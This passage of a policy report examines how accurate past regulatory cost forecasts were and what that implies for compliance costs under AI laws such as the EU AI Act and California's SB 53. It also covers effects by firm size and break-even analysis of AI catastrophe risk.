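The surveys are weak evidence. The 2010 estimate ranges from €1.1 billion to €4.1 billion, which just includes the original forecast, and the 2013 estimate relies on answers from 86 companies. A comparison with the agency's accounts is also inconclusive. The agency had collected €581 million in fees by 2016, nearly twice the forecast, but some of that was for other services, and companies outside the EU made half of the registrations.

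Some costs fell with practice. Each chemical in the 2013 round cost about €153,000 to register, 21% less than the forecast. An application to keep using a dangerous chemical cost nearly €230,000 in 2013 and about €120,000 two or three years later. Safety data sheets cost more, at about €36,000 per chemical instead of €20,000.

Nothing like Arthur D. Little's worst case happened. In one survey, almost a third of companies said they had been affected when a supplier withdrew a chemical because of registration costs, and some had to reformulate products or lost markets. But only about 20% of companies raised prices after the 2013 deadline, and most absorbed the cost. The law that passed was milder than the plans the consultants examined, so the outcome is an imperfect test of their method. Still, the official forecast was much closer than the industry forecast, with an error of perhaps a half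 compared with one of many times.

### Twenty-five rules compared

To see whether forecasts usually run high or low, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, collected 25 rules, mostly American rules on pollution or workplace safety, whose costs someone had estimated both before and after they took effect. They called a forecast accurate if the later estimate fell within 25% of it, or within the forecast's own margin of error.

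| | Forecast too high | Accurate | Forecast too low | Couldn't tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of pollution cut | 9 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Cost per unit of pollution | 12 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Total cost | 12 | 5 | 2 | 6 |

According to the abstract, total costs were forecast too low for six rules, but six is the count for unit costs. The researchers found only two rules whose total costs were forecast too low, both of them small rules.

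State and foreign agencies issued only seven of the rules but made six of the 12 overestimates of unit cost. The two federal agencies in the sample, which regulate the environment and workplace safety, overestimated unit cost about as often as they underestimated it. They still tended to overestimate total cost because companies cut less pollution than the agencies had predicted.

Suppose, for example, that a regulator expects 100 factories to cut 75 tonnes each, at €200,000 per factory. It forecasts a cost of €20 million and a cut of 7,500 tonnes. If only 60 factories make the change, the cost is €12 million and the cut is 4,500 tonnes. Both forecasts were two-thirds too high, although the regulator had the cost per factory right. Harrington and colleagues note that in such cases society both spends less and benefits less.

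If the other 40 factories did nothing because they had already cleaned up for their own reasons, the air is as clean as the regulator hoped, but less of the improvement is due to the rule. If they ignored the rule, the air is dirtier than the regulator hoped. The sample includes forecasts that were wrong for each of these reasons. The forecast for a 1972 rule on asbestos overestimated how much of it workers were breathing in before the rule. A rule on coke ovens, which turn coal into fuel for steelmaking, cost far less than expected, largely because many companies didn't comply.

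### Why agencies forecast too much

People who think forecasts are too high usually cite innovation as the reason. When an American agency limited workers' exposure to vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastic, the industry had a new process on the market within a year, and the direct cost was about a fifth to a quarter of the forecast. In 1986 nobody had a commercial way to make the chemical that would replace ozone-destroying gases in car air conditioners, but by 1991 most new American cars used it. Some improvements were simpler. Officials expected a limit on one pesticide residue to force farmers to destroy 17,000 cattle, but farmers changed their practices and had to destroy three.

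Innovation alone can't explain why these forecasts tend to be too high, because governments usually underestimate the cost of roads, railways and weapons, which also benefit from new technology. Harrington and colleagues found several other reasons in how American agencies work. An agency often has to prove that companies can meet a limit, so it bases its estimate on an existing technology. Companies will use that technology only if they find nothing cheaper, so the forecast is closer to a maximum than to an average. Agencies also soften their rules between the draft and the final version, and they don't always update the cost estimate.

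Complaints are also one-sided, because companies object when an agency's cost estimate is too low, but nobody has much reason to object when it is too high. The forecast for a formaldehyde rule was too high because it missed an important substitute, and the researchers think someone would have caught the error if it had made the estimate too low.

The sample also overrepresents rules that use economic incentives, such as tradable pollution permits. Economists like permit trading, partly because permit prices make the cost easy to observe. Eight of the 25 rules used economic incentives, a much larger share than in regulation as a whole, and forecasts of the unit cost were too high for seven of them.

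### Later reviews

In a later review, *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, Morgenstern (2018) compiled nine case studies of more recent American rules, with 34 comparisons of forecast and outcome. Of the 12 cost forecasts, ten were too high and two were too low. Of the 22 benefit forecasts, ten were too high, six were too low and six were accurate.

The count of ten overestimates to two underestimates is weaker evidence of a bias than it looks. Five of the ten overestimates come from a single study of efficiency standards for home appliances. Another four come from one loan programme for sewage plants, counted once for each of four states. Counting each study once gives three overestimates and two underestimates. Morgenstern himself sees only a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits, and thinks the cases are too few and too varied for statistical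 conclusions.

One of the two underestimates was large. The United States required fuel companies to blend in growing amounts of biofuel, and in 2013 the credits they used to comply cost up to 1,400% more than the official estimate. The credit price is an upper limit on the true cost and reflected some speculation, but even the average price was well above the forecast.

Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021), in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, reviewed 28 studies of 13 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules to see how companies had complied and what they had paid. According to the abstract, companies complied with nearly 70% of the rules using substantially different methods from those the EPA expected. The main text reports some difference in methods for 10 of the 13 rules, or 77%.

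The agency expected most car plants to meet a rule on paint fumes by installing equipment to treat the fumes. Manufacturers instead changed the paint at all their plants at once, which cost much less. Some paper mills met a rule on bleaching without new equipment by making less bleached paper. The agency also expected railways to rebuild most of their long-distance engines to a cleaner standard, but they rebuilt only 6%, apparently putting off the work and accepting higher running costs.

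A forecast can therefore be wrong even when all its prices are right, if the agency priced equipment that companies didn't buy. Fraas and colleagues traced errors in eight cases to mistaken assumptions about what would have happened without the rule, and in six to poor allowance for innovation. Innovation didn't always lower the cost. The biofuel forecast counted on large amounts of fuel from grasses and farm waste, but the technology to make that fuel cheaply was never developed.

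The researchers could judge the forecast of total cost for only three rules. Two forecasts were probably too high and one was about right. Four forecasts of unit cost were probably too high and at least two were probably too low, though the evidence often came from only some of the companies. They drew no general conclusion about whether forecasts tend to be too high or too low.

### Why an average ratio can mislead

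Reviewers often divide each forecast by the realised cost and average the results. Simpson (2011), in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?*, showed that an average above one doesn't imply that regulators exaggerate. The average is usually above one, and many readers wrongly infer exaggeration from it.

Suppose a government passes two laws and forecasts that each will cost €100 million.

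| | Forecast | Realised cost | Forecast ÷ realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law A | €100m | €50m | 2.00 |
| Law B | €100m | €150m | 0.67 |
| Average | €100m | €100m | 1.33 |

The government forecast total costs of €200 million, and the laws cost that much, so the forecasts were right on average. Yet the average ratio of forecast to actual cost is 1.33, which makes the forecasts look 33% too high. This happens because the ratio can rise without limit when a law costs less than forecast but can't fall below zero when it costs more. If the laws had cost €10 million and €190 million, the average ratio would be 5.3, even though the forecasts would still be unbiased. Dividing actual cost by forecast cost instead gives an average of exactly one in both cases.

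Counting how many forecasts were too high can also mislead. Suppose ten laws are each forecast to cost €100 million. Nine cost €80 million and the tenth costs €280 million. Nine of the ten forecasts were too high, but the total is the €1 billion that the government expected. Costs probably follow this pattern to some extent, because a law's total cost is the cost per company multiplied by the number of companies, and it becomes extremely high only in the rare case where both turn out high.

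Simpson tried a better test on 18 American, Canadian, British and Dutch rules, fitting a straight line relating forecasts to later estimates. If forecasts are right on average, the line passes through zero and has a slope of one. His slope was 0.95, close enough to one that he couldn't reject the idea that forecasts are unbiased. But its margin of error runs from about 0.78 to 1.12, so the test could miss a moderate bias in either direction. He repeats this caution in the journal version, *Do regulators overestimate the costs of regulation?* (2015), where he says that failing to find bias in a few noisy figures is not a strong argument that there is none.

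The spread in forecast accuracy was much more striking than the average. Forecasts ranged from a fifth of the later figure for one rule to more than 11 times the later figure for another. Simpson concluded that the problem with forecasts may be inaccuracy rather than bias. The Dutch forecasts were the most accurate. Their total for eight environmental rules came within 13% of the later total, which Dutch researchers attributed to good national statistics. Industry forecasts were the least accurate. An earlier survey found that industry had predicted more than twice the eventual cost in 11 of 12 cases.

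### How far this applies to AI laws

Forecasts of AI compliance costs may run high because the technology changes quickly and could do much of the compliance work itself. But the environmental rules that cost less than forecast mostly set a limit and let companies choose how to meet it. A carmaker could change its paint, for example, because the rule limited fumes without specifying equipment. The AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to keep documentation and run a quality management system, even if they find a cheaper way to make their products safe. They can automate the paperwork but can't replace it with a better method. California's SB 53 leaves developers more choice because they write their own safety frameworks, so innovation should reduce its cost more.

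REACH is the better comparison for the AI Act, and its first round cost more than forecast. Both laws require testing and documentation, and both gained duties after the Commission had published its cost estimate. Both forecasts also depended on officials' expectation that certain tools would be ready in time, namely computer models of toxicity for REACH and harmonised standards for the AI Act. The GDPR and the Medical Device Regulation also changed considerably between the forecast and the final text.

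A forecast can overestimate the cost of each duty in a draft law and still underestimate the cost of the final law, because legislators may add duties. Suppose officials estimate that a draft will cost companies €100 million. Companies then find ways to do every task in it for 30% less, but legislators add duties that cost €60 million, so the law costs €130 million. A study of only the original duties would find that officials overestimated the cost, even though companies pay €30 million more than forecast. For the AI Act, the added duties have probably had the larger effect so far, because the 2021 estimate left out the duties on general-purpose models.

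REACH cost far more than forecast at the first deadline and less at the second, after companies had learned how to comply. AI laws will probably follow the same pattern, with high costs while guidance is missing and lower costs once suppliers have templates and tools. If so, a ten-year average would understate what a company must spend in the first year.

In forecasts for frontier developers, the most likely mistake is miscounting the companies that will have to change their behaviour. If an estimator assumes that ten companies will have to start testing their models and seven already do, the forecast will overstate both the cost and the safety gained, though the estimated cost per company that changes may still be right. If companies promise tests and don't carry them out, the law will also look cheap, as the coke oven rule did.

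Past forecasting errors were large enough that the exact figure is not worth arguing over for too long. If the Commission's estimate of €10,000 for a high-risk AI system were as wrong as the worst forecasts in Simpson's sample, the real cost could be anywhere from about €900 to about €48,000. The CEPS study's figure of €29,277, which people have disputed since 2021, is well within that range.

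## How compliance costs affect which firms survive

Which firms survive a new law depends largely on how much of the compliance cost is fixed, meaning that a firm pays the same amount whether it has ten customers or ten thousand. Officials can therefore forecast the total cost correctly without knowing which firms will survive.

Suppose two companies sell the same hiring software for €10,000 a year and spend €6,000 a year serving each customer. One has 20 customers, which leaves it €80,000 a year, and the other has 500, which leaves it €2 million. A new law then costs each company €100,000 a year, or €5,000 per customer for the small one and €200 for the large one. The small company can't raise its price by half when its rival needs only 2% more, so it loses money and closes. At these prices, any company needs at least 25 customers to cover the cost of the law.

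Most start-ups begin with fewer than 25 customers, so they need investors who will cover losses for longer, and some will never launch. The large company picks up some of the closed company's customers and can raise its price a little without attracting a new competitor. One-off costs also favor the large company. Once it has paid to set up a quality management system, it only has to earn enough to maintain it, while a newcomer also has to earn back the setup cost.

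Firm size matters less when a compliance cost grows with the firm's activity, such as the time spent answering customers' queries. Legislators can also place heavier duties on large firms. California's SB 53 does this with a revenue test, and the European Commission proposed in 2025 to let public bodies charge very large companies more for reusing public data.

A certificate can even favour the small firm. A hospital that would never buy a triage tool from an unknown start-up might buy one that an outside assessor has checked. An established supplier needs a certificate less because the hospital already trusts it. The start-up gains overall if the extra sales earn it more than the certificate costs.

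### The AI Act's costs by firm size

The CEPS team estimated how the cost of a quality management system and a first product's assessment varies with size, in its *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*. For firms with up to 100 employees it used this formula:

total cost = fixed cost + variable cost × staff ÷ 100

A firm without a quality management system has a fixed cost of €167,100 to €235,625 and a variable cost of €97,300 to €165,825. The table applies the formula to three sizes of firm.

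| Staff | First year | First year, per employee | Each later year, per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | €177,000–252,000 | €17,700–25,200 | €7,140 |
| 50 | €216,000–319,000 | €4,320–6,380 | €1,428 |
| 100 | €264,400–401,450 | €2,644–4,015 | €714 |

At the low end, the 50-person firm pays 63% more per employee than the 100-person firm in the first year, and twice as much in every later year. The gap widens because the team treated the yearly audit and the full-time compliance employee (€62,400) as entirely fixed costs.

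These results depend on the team's assumption that half of the set-up and audit costs were fixed and the other half rose with the number of staff. The team had to assume a split because all its figures came from one expert's description of a 100-person firm. If all the one-off costs rose with staff, the 50-person firm would pay only 27% more per employee in the first year, and if none did, it would pay twice as much.

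The row for ten employees is the least realistic, since few firms that small would hire someone full-time to handle their paperwork. If an existing employee spent a fifth of their time on it instead, the first-year cost would fall by about €50,000 but would still be at least €12,700 per employee.

Most makers of high-risk AI can also assess their own products instead of paying outside auditors. That would save the 50-person firm between €60,000 and €88,000 in the first year.

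A firm's experience affects its compliance costs as much as its size does. The team estimates that a firm of 50 people that already has a quality management system pays €159,000 to €202,000. Excluding the compliance employee, whom such a firm would have anyway, the cost is €97,000 to €140,000. A newcomer of the same size pays more than twice as much.

The team acknowledged that the upfront cost could keep small firms out of the market. At its workshop, some participants suggested that small firms share the cost of quality management through a common platform, and others pointed to Singapore, which subsidises testing. Some interviewees said they might avoid making regulated AI.

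The team noted that total compliance costs would be lower if firms avoided the regulated market. This makes the total a misleading guide to the harm. If 100 firms, each with 50 people, had to pay €216,000 apiece, the total would be €21.6 million. If the law drove 40 of them out of the market, the total would fall to about €13 million and the law would look cheaper.

### Four estimates for one company

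*The AI Act*, a report by Pellegrino, Mancini and colleagues for the consultancy Intellera, used four methods to estimate compliance costs for a hypothetical AI company. The company had 150 employees, 50 of them developers, and revenue of about €23 million, 15% of which it spent on research and development.

| Method | Yearly cost | Share of revenue | Full-time staff needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEPS rate of about 17%, applied to revenue | €3.98m | 17.3% | 71 |
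| CEPS rate, applied to research and development | €611,000 | 2.7% | 11 |
| Software subscriptions plus 4% of research and development | €301,200 | 1.3% | 2.75 |
| The same, with help from public innovation hubs | €229,444 | 1.0% | 2 |

(All four include the cost of an outside check.)

Under the first method, the company would need more compliance staff than developers, which Pellegrino and colleagues considered hardly feasible. The first two methods also can't show whether small firms are at a disadvantage, because they set compliance costs almost in proportion to revenue or research spending. A company a tenth of the size would therefore pay little more than a tenth as much.

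The third method can show how compliance takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue, because €163,200 of its total is for subscriptions, quality management and the outside check, which might cost a smaller company just as much. A company with 30 employees and a fifth of the revenue would then pay about €190,800, or 4.1% of its revenue, which is three times the larger company's share.

The third method uses 4%, the midpoint of a range of 2% to 6%. The ends of that range give totals of €232,200 and €370,200, a difference larger than the €72,000 that the fourth method saves. That saving assumes that the EU's innovation hubs, which help small firms adopt digital technology, would do all of a company's record-keeping and half of its work on information for users. Unless the hubs do this work more cheaply, taxpayers will pay the €72,000 instead.

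### How officials forecast entry

Few official estimates say how many firms a rule will keep out of a market. The European Commission made a forecast of this kind in its 2025 staff paper, for data intermediaries, companies that help others share data. EU law makes them offer this service through a separate legal entity, and the Commission proposed to drop that requirement. It estimated how many more firms would enter the market in four steps:

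1. A data intermediary has fixed costs of about €250,000 a year.
2. A separate entity costs €40,000 a year to run and €2,125 to set up. Together these are 17% of the fixed costs.
3. For every 1% fall in fixed costs, the number of providers rises by 0.8% to 1.4%. Economists call this ratio an elasticity. A 17% fall therefore brings 14% to 24% more providers.
4. Starting from 150 providers, that makes 21 to 36 more.

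The elasticity in the third step is the weakest part. The Commission cited no study for it and reasoned only that companies respond more to costs in markets where the barriers are mostly administrative. If the elasticity were 0.3, the change would add about eight new providers.

The figure of 150 providers is also doubtful, because it comes from an earlier impact assessment's estimate of the most the EU might ever have. The Commission itself described the market as small and at an early stage. If only 30 providers existed, the same calculation would add four to seven.

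The saving may matter less than the Commission supposed, because data intermediaries had told it they struggled to find a profitable business model. A company without enough customers will not enter the market to save €42,000. But some firms could save much more. One medium-sized company said splitting off its service would cost more than €1 million.

The same method can give a rough idea of how the AI Act might affect entry. The €216,000 from the CEPS formula would add 11% to the fixed costs of a 50-person start-up that spends €2 million a year on them. The Commission's elasticities imply 9% to 15% fewer entrants. Nobody has measured this elasticity for AI companies, so a wider range of 0.3 to 3 would be easier to defend. That range would give 3% to 32% fewer entrants.

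### Apps that left and apps that never arrived

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store every quarter from July 2016 to October 2019. The number of apps leaving the store rose from about 100,000 a quarter to 600,000 when the GDPR took effect. Over the surrounding year, 1.4 million apps left, about 1.1 million more than usual, and the number of apps on offer fell by a third.

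The apps that left accounted for only about 3% of usage, so most users would hardly have noticed. The developers knew these apps had few users and could see that they weren't worth bringing into compliance.

The drop in new apps mattered more. Entry fell by 47%, and the number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%. Janßen and colleagues concluded that many of the missing apps would have been popular. If developers could predict which apps would succeed, the law would have discouraged mainly the weak ones, and the number of successful apps would have fallen much less. Janßen and colleagues then modelled how users choose between apps and estimated that in the long run users would lose about 32% of the benefit they get from apps.

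The study by Janßen and colleagues has no comparison group, because the GDPR affected developers almost everywhere. In the year after it took effect, 42% of apps by EU developers left Google's store, compared with 38% to 50% of apps from six countries outside the EU, such as Japan and India. Either the GDPR affected apps from those countries too, or something else was driving apps out worldwide. Google removed more than 700,000 apps for breaking its rules during 2017, although Janßen and colleagues argue that its policy changes came at the wrong time to explain the jump in exits.

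Other patterns do point to the GDPR. Within a quarter, 30% of the apps that asked for privacy-sensitive permissions, such as access to a phone's location or contacts, had left, compared with 16% of other apps. The number of new apps also halved in Apple's store, which Google doesn't control.

The number of new apps entering Google's store kept falling, from about 100,000 a quarter after the GDPR to about 60,000 in 2020. A one-time rise in costs would more likely cause a single drop, so part of the decline probably had other causes.

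Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers in October 2019. Because of the GDPR, one in seven had removed an app, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one they had already developed. These shares are much smaller than the changes in the store, but the survey missed developers who had given up, and it counted developers rather than apps, and many developers have several apps. The GDPR probably reduced the number of new apps, but by less than the full 47%.

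Privacy improved somewhat. The share of new apps that asked for at least one sensitive permission fell from about half before the law to 44% afterwards, though part of that fall continued an earlier trend.

### When customers choose the larger supplier

A law can also favour large firms by changing what their customers buy. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) found in *Privacy & market concentration* that websites were using 15% fewer outside vendors a week after the GDPR took effect. Websites tended to keep the largest vendors, so the market became 17% more concentrated, mostly because Google and Facebook gained share.

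Vendor concentration could have risen even without fixed compliance costs. A website that can't check whether each vendor complies will keep the ones it trusts or can least do without, so a small vendor could have lost business even if it followed the law perfectly. Johnson and colleagues also found that concentration rose whether or not a website asked its visitors for consent, which suggests that the websites, not their visitors, were choosing the large vendors.

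The cuts and the extra concentration had both disappeared by the end of 2018, except in advertising, which still had 6% fewer vendors per site and 6% more concentration than before the law. Regulators didn't fine websites over these practices until the end of 2020, so websites may have become less careful. Vendor use had also been growing for years, which could hide a lasting effect. The researchers had no price data, so they don't know whether the large vendors charged more.

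Under the AI Act, a bank that has to answer for its credit-scoring software might similarly switch from a small supplier to a well-known one. The lost contract would not appear in either firm's compliance costs. Clear guidance or a recognised certificate would make the switch less likely, because the bank could check that the small supplier complied.

### Compliance work in small, medium and large firms

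American wage data do not show the smallest firms spending the largest share of their budgets on compliance, as they would if every compliance cost were fixed. In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi and Zhang estimated how much of each firm's wage bill pays for complying with regulation, using records of the jobs at each workplace and descriptions of the tasks those jobs involve.

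In a 2023 version of their paper, Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic estimated that compliance takes 1.34% to 3.33% of the average firm's wage bill and cost $239 billion in wages in 2014. The share is highest in firms with around 500 employees, where it is about 47% greater than in the smallest firms, and it falls again in larger firms. In an earlier draft, they estimated that medium-sized firms' costs were nearly 40% above those of both small and large firms, according to The Regulatory Review's *Estimating the Impact of Regulation on Business*.

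Kenan Institute's *Up to Code* suggests that the share may be low in small firms because lighter rules apply to them. A firm of 500 has usually outgrown the exemptions but has fewer employees than a much larger firm to spread fixed costs over. The pattern is therefore consistent with fixed costs burdening small firms, since the current system already protects many of them.

The method probably misses some of small firms' compliance costs. It measures wages, so it leaves out both the unpaid time owners spend on forms and the fees of outside lawyers and accountants. In a brief for the Cato Institute, a think tank, Trebbi and colleagues cite industry surveys in which outside advisers make up only 2.8% of compliance costs in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing, but small firms may rely on them more. Firms that closed or never opened because of regulation don't appear in the data.

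A study by the National Association of Manufacturers (NAM, 2023) estimated that federal regulation costs manufacturers $50,100 per employee in firms with fewer than 50 staff and $24,800 in those with 100 or more. Environmental rules account for the whole gap, costing the small firms $40,700 per employee and the large ones $12,500. Other economic regulation costs the small firms less per employee. The study therefore shows that small firms face higher costs per employee mainly from pollution rules, and it provides little evidence about rules that require documents and tests. NAM also represents companies that would benefit from weaker rules.

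### Exemptions and the firms just below them

Legislators often respond to fixed costs by exempting small firms, but an exemption gives a firm just below the limit a reason to stay there. In France, many labour rules begin at 50 employees. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen found that the share of firms that innovate drops sharply just below the limit, and that firms there increase their innovation less when demand grows. They estimated that the rules reduce innovation across the economy by about 5%.

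Exempting firms with fewer than 50 employees from the AI Act would also give them a reason to stop growing. On the CEPS figures, hiring the fiftieth employee could cost a firm without a quality management system at least €216,000, several times that person's salary. Firms would have less reason to stop at 49 if the duties were phased in, or began two years after a firm crossed the limit.

SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold should discourage growth much less. In the invented example with ten frontier developers, each had yearly costs of $3.68 million, excluding delays. If all of those costs began at $500 million in revenue and a developer kept 20 cents of each extra dollar as profit, it would need about $18 million more revenue to cover them. That is under 4% growth, which a fast-growing AI company might manage in a few weeks.

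A developer can more easily stay under a limit based on computing power, because it can train a model slightly below the threshold without losing revenue or customers. As training methods improve, it gives up less by doing so.

Size-based exemptions can also exempt small firms that can do a lot of harm. Bommasani and colleagues warned California against relying on the usual measures of company size, because a small developer can build an influential and potentially risky model, as DeepSeek did. A headcount test could also classify OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as small, while regulating a large company in another industry that was only trying out AI.

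They recommend choosing a threshold that fits the purpose of the law. A legislator who wants to protect start-ups can use headcount or revenue. One who wants to prevent misuse can use tests of what a model can do, and one worried about wide disruption can count a model's users. A law with several of these purposes may need more than one threshold. For example, it could exempt start-ups from a yearly audit but still require them to test a model that might help someone carry out a cyberattack.

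An exemption may also protect a firm less than legislators expect. A bank that has to document its own AI systems might demand the same documents from every supplier, including exempt ones.

### Do large AI companies want regulation to shut out rivals?

Critics of AI laws often say that the biggest developers support the laws to keep competitors out. Economists call it regulatory capture when companies shape regulation to their own advantage.

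A fixed compliance cost takes up a larger share of a smaller developer's revenue. A cost of $3.68 million is 0.007% of revenue for a developer that earns $50 billion a year and 0.6% for one that earns $600 million. Developers that already publish safety frameworks also face lower additional costs, as Anthropic implied when it supported SB 53. Large companies can also spare more people for the committees that write technical standards.

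Support for SB 53 fits poorly with the claim that large AI companies back regulation to shut out smaller rivals. Anthropic supported the bill even though the bill's revenue test spares start-ups most of the heavier duties. A company trying to shut out start-ups would have opposed that exemption. OpenAI, which was also large enough to gain from a barrier to entry, opposed the bill. The claim could still be true of rivals just above the revenue threshold, for whom compliance costs are proportionally higher.

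Compliance is also a small barrier compared with the price of chips. By The Future Society's figures, it comes to less than 1% of the investment in a very large model, even if ten models share the hardware. A newcomer that can raise the money for the model can probably cover compliance too. This argument is weaker for companies that adapt someone else's model, because they spend far less on computing and a fixed legal cost would take up more of their budget.

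Self-interest can also lead a company to support a useful law. If one developer spends $10 million a year on safety tests and a competitor spends nothing, the competitor can charge less. A law that requires the tests raises the competitor's costs and helps the first developer. If the tests prevent serious accidents, the public gains as well, even if the first developer lobbied only to protect its profits.

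The worry is more serious for rules that require approval before release. A three-month delay might cost a large company a small part of its sales, but a start-up with one product would have nothing to sell. Audits could have a similar effect if assessors are scarce and give priority to their largest clients. A lower computing threshold, which Anthropic has recommended, could also extend the rules to smaller rivals, though it might affect Anthropic more than most companies.

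An estimate can show the cost of each duty as a share of revenue for small, medium and large developers. If a $2 million audit accounts for most of the difference in burden between small and large developers, for example, legislators could base the audit fee on revenue or let small developers share an auditor, while still requiring safety tests for everyone.

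## Judging the safety gained for the burden imposed

A $2 million audit is worth requiring if it prevents more than $2 million of harm, whoever pays for it. Economists can make this comparison in three ways, each of which needs different information about the benefit.

### Three calculations

The fullest version puts both sides in money:

net benefit = harm avoided − cost

For a rare disaster, the expected harm avoided in a year is the fall in its probability multiplied by the loss if it happens. A law that cuts the yearly chance of a $50 billion disaster from 0.5% to 0.4% avoids $50 million of expected harm a year. If the law costs $30 million a year, its net benefit is $20 million a year.

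When people might die, an estimate of the loss has to put a price on lives. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying this year by one in 10,000, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this the value of a statistical life. American agencies mostly infer it from the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs. The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of $7 million to $16.5 million, according to Shulman and Thornley in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* Agencies also discount later benefits, so $1 million ten years from now counts as $744,000 at 3% a year and $508,000 at 7%.

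The second method leaves the benefit in its own units:

cost per life saved = cost ÷ lives saved

Suppose a rule on car brakes costs $60 million a year and saves 12 lives, while a rule on headrests costs $20 million and saves eight. The brake rule costs $5 million per life saved and the headrest rule $2.5 million, so the headrest rule should come first. The government can rank the rules this way without deciding what a life is worth. It needs that value only to decide the highest cost per life saved it will accept.

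Even in car safety, the count leaves out some benefits. The law professor Sunstein (2024) describes how the Department of Transportation justified a rear-visibility rule meant to stop drivers from backing over people. The department argued that the standard value of $9 million per life might be too low, because many victims were small children and some parents had killed their own child. It also cited fairness to old and disabled people, and easier parking, which it couldn't quantify.

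For AI, the natural unit of safety gained is a serious incident avoided. Counting incidents works only if they are alike. To compare a law that prevents ten leaks of customer emails with one that prevents a single hospital shutdown, someone has to weight the incidents.

Break-even analysis is for cases where nobody knows how far a law reduces the risk. It turns the first formula around:

cut in probability needed = cost ÷ loss

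Break-even analysis finds the smallest effect that would justify the law, and legislators then judge whether the law is likely to do that much. Sunstein (2014) discusses rules for which regulators can't assign probabilities to the possible outcomes. Economists call this uncertainty, as distinct from risk, where the odds are known. Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guidance to agencies, recommends break-even analysis, which it calls "threshold analysis", when benefits are hard to quantify. It treats the resulting figures as one aid to a decision.

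### Break-even for the ten developers

In the invented example of ten frontier developers, a law that delays no releases costs $36.8 million a year. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the law would have to cut the yearly probability of one by 0.0037 percentage points to break even. The version that delays every release by a week costs $246.8 million a year and would have to cut the probability by 0.025 points.

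Those numbers are hard to judge without a baseline risk. If the catastrophe has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, the cheaper law has to remove about 4% of the risk and the more expensive one about 25%. It is easy to believe that testing and audits prevent one such disaster in 27, but much harder to believe that a week's wait helps prevent one in four.

The size of the loss matters as much as the cost. The table keeps the yearly probability at 0.1% and gives the share of the risk that each law must remove.

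| Loss | Law costing $36.8m | Law costing $246.8m |
|---|---|---|
| $10bn | Cannot break even | Cannot break even |
| $100bn | 37% | Cannot break even |
| $1tn | 3.7% | 25% |
| $10tn | 0.37% | 2.5% |

At this probability, a disaster must cause at least $36.8 billion in losses for the cheaper law to pay for itself, even if the law prevents every such disaster. For the more expensive law, the minimum is $246.8 billion. A loss of $1 trillion is not an extreme assumption, since Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that the Covid-19 pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion.

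Smaller disasters are presumably more likely, and a law that prevents large ones should prevent some small ones too. If a $10 billion accident has a 2% chance each year, it adds $200 million of expected harm to the $1 billion from the catastrophe. The cheaper law has to remove only about 3% of this $1.2 billion, and the more expensive one 21%.

The comparison also has to use the law's cost to society, which excludes sales that developers lose to rivals. If half of the developers' lost sales go to rivals, the more expensive law costs $141.8 million and must cut risk by 14% to justify that cost. The $141.8 million still leaves out customers' losses. If a delayed model would have helped doctors save ten lives a day, a week's delay would mean 70 lives lost, or $700 million at $10 million per life.

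A law can reduce only the part of the risk it reaches. If the developers it covers account for a tenth of the total risk, it has to remove 37% of their share to cut the total by 3.7%. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI policy, warns that strict and broad UK rules might deny people the technology's benefits without much reducing global risks. The paper still considers frontier systems powerful enough to need their own rules. It argues that the economic gains will come mainly from using AI, so rules on the few companies that develop it should sacrifice less growth than rules on everyone who uses it.

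### How much spending a catastrophe could justify

Some economists have tried to work out the benefit side directly. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asks what share of national income the United States should devote to preventing AI from killing everyone. His baseline makes these assumptions:

- Without any spending, there is a 1% chance of extinction, which comes once, after ten years.
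- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- A life is worth $10 million, and future generations count for nothing.

Jones finds that the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years. If the risk is half as large, the best level falls to 8.3%, and if only a fifth of the risk can be removed, it is 5.9%. Counting one future generation the size of the present one raises the best level to 29.5%.

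Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values for these inputs. The best level averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, he called 1% a minimum, which comes to more than $310 billion a year. In a third of the runs, however, the best level was zero.

An approximate formula in the paper explains the zeros. Spending is worthwhile only if

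effectiveness × years × value of the removable risk > 1

Effectiveness is the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate, here 0.5. Jones puts the value of the removable risk, meaning what people would pay to be rid of it, at 60% of a year's GDP. Multiplying effectiveness by this value and by ten years gives 3, which is above 1, so spending is worthwhile. If the chance of extinction is 0.1% instead of 1%, the result is 0.3 and the best level of spending is zero.

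The baseline result does not fit these inputs, though. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs each American about $134,000, using Jones's figure of $85,000 for GDP per person. It lowers the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. The recommended spending therefore costs about four times as much as its benefit is worth. The model appears to count one year of spending but ten years of its effects.

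If all ten years count as a cost, the first dollar returns about 40 cents and the best level of spending at the baseline is zero. The chance of extinction would have to be about 2.5% for the first dollar to pay for itself. A great deal of spending could still be justified, because the median answer in the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, although these estimates were not for a single decade.

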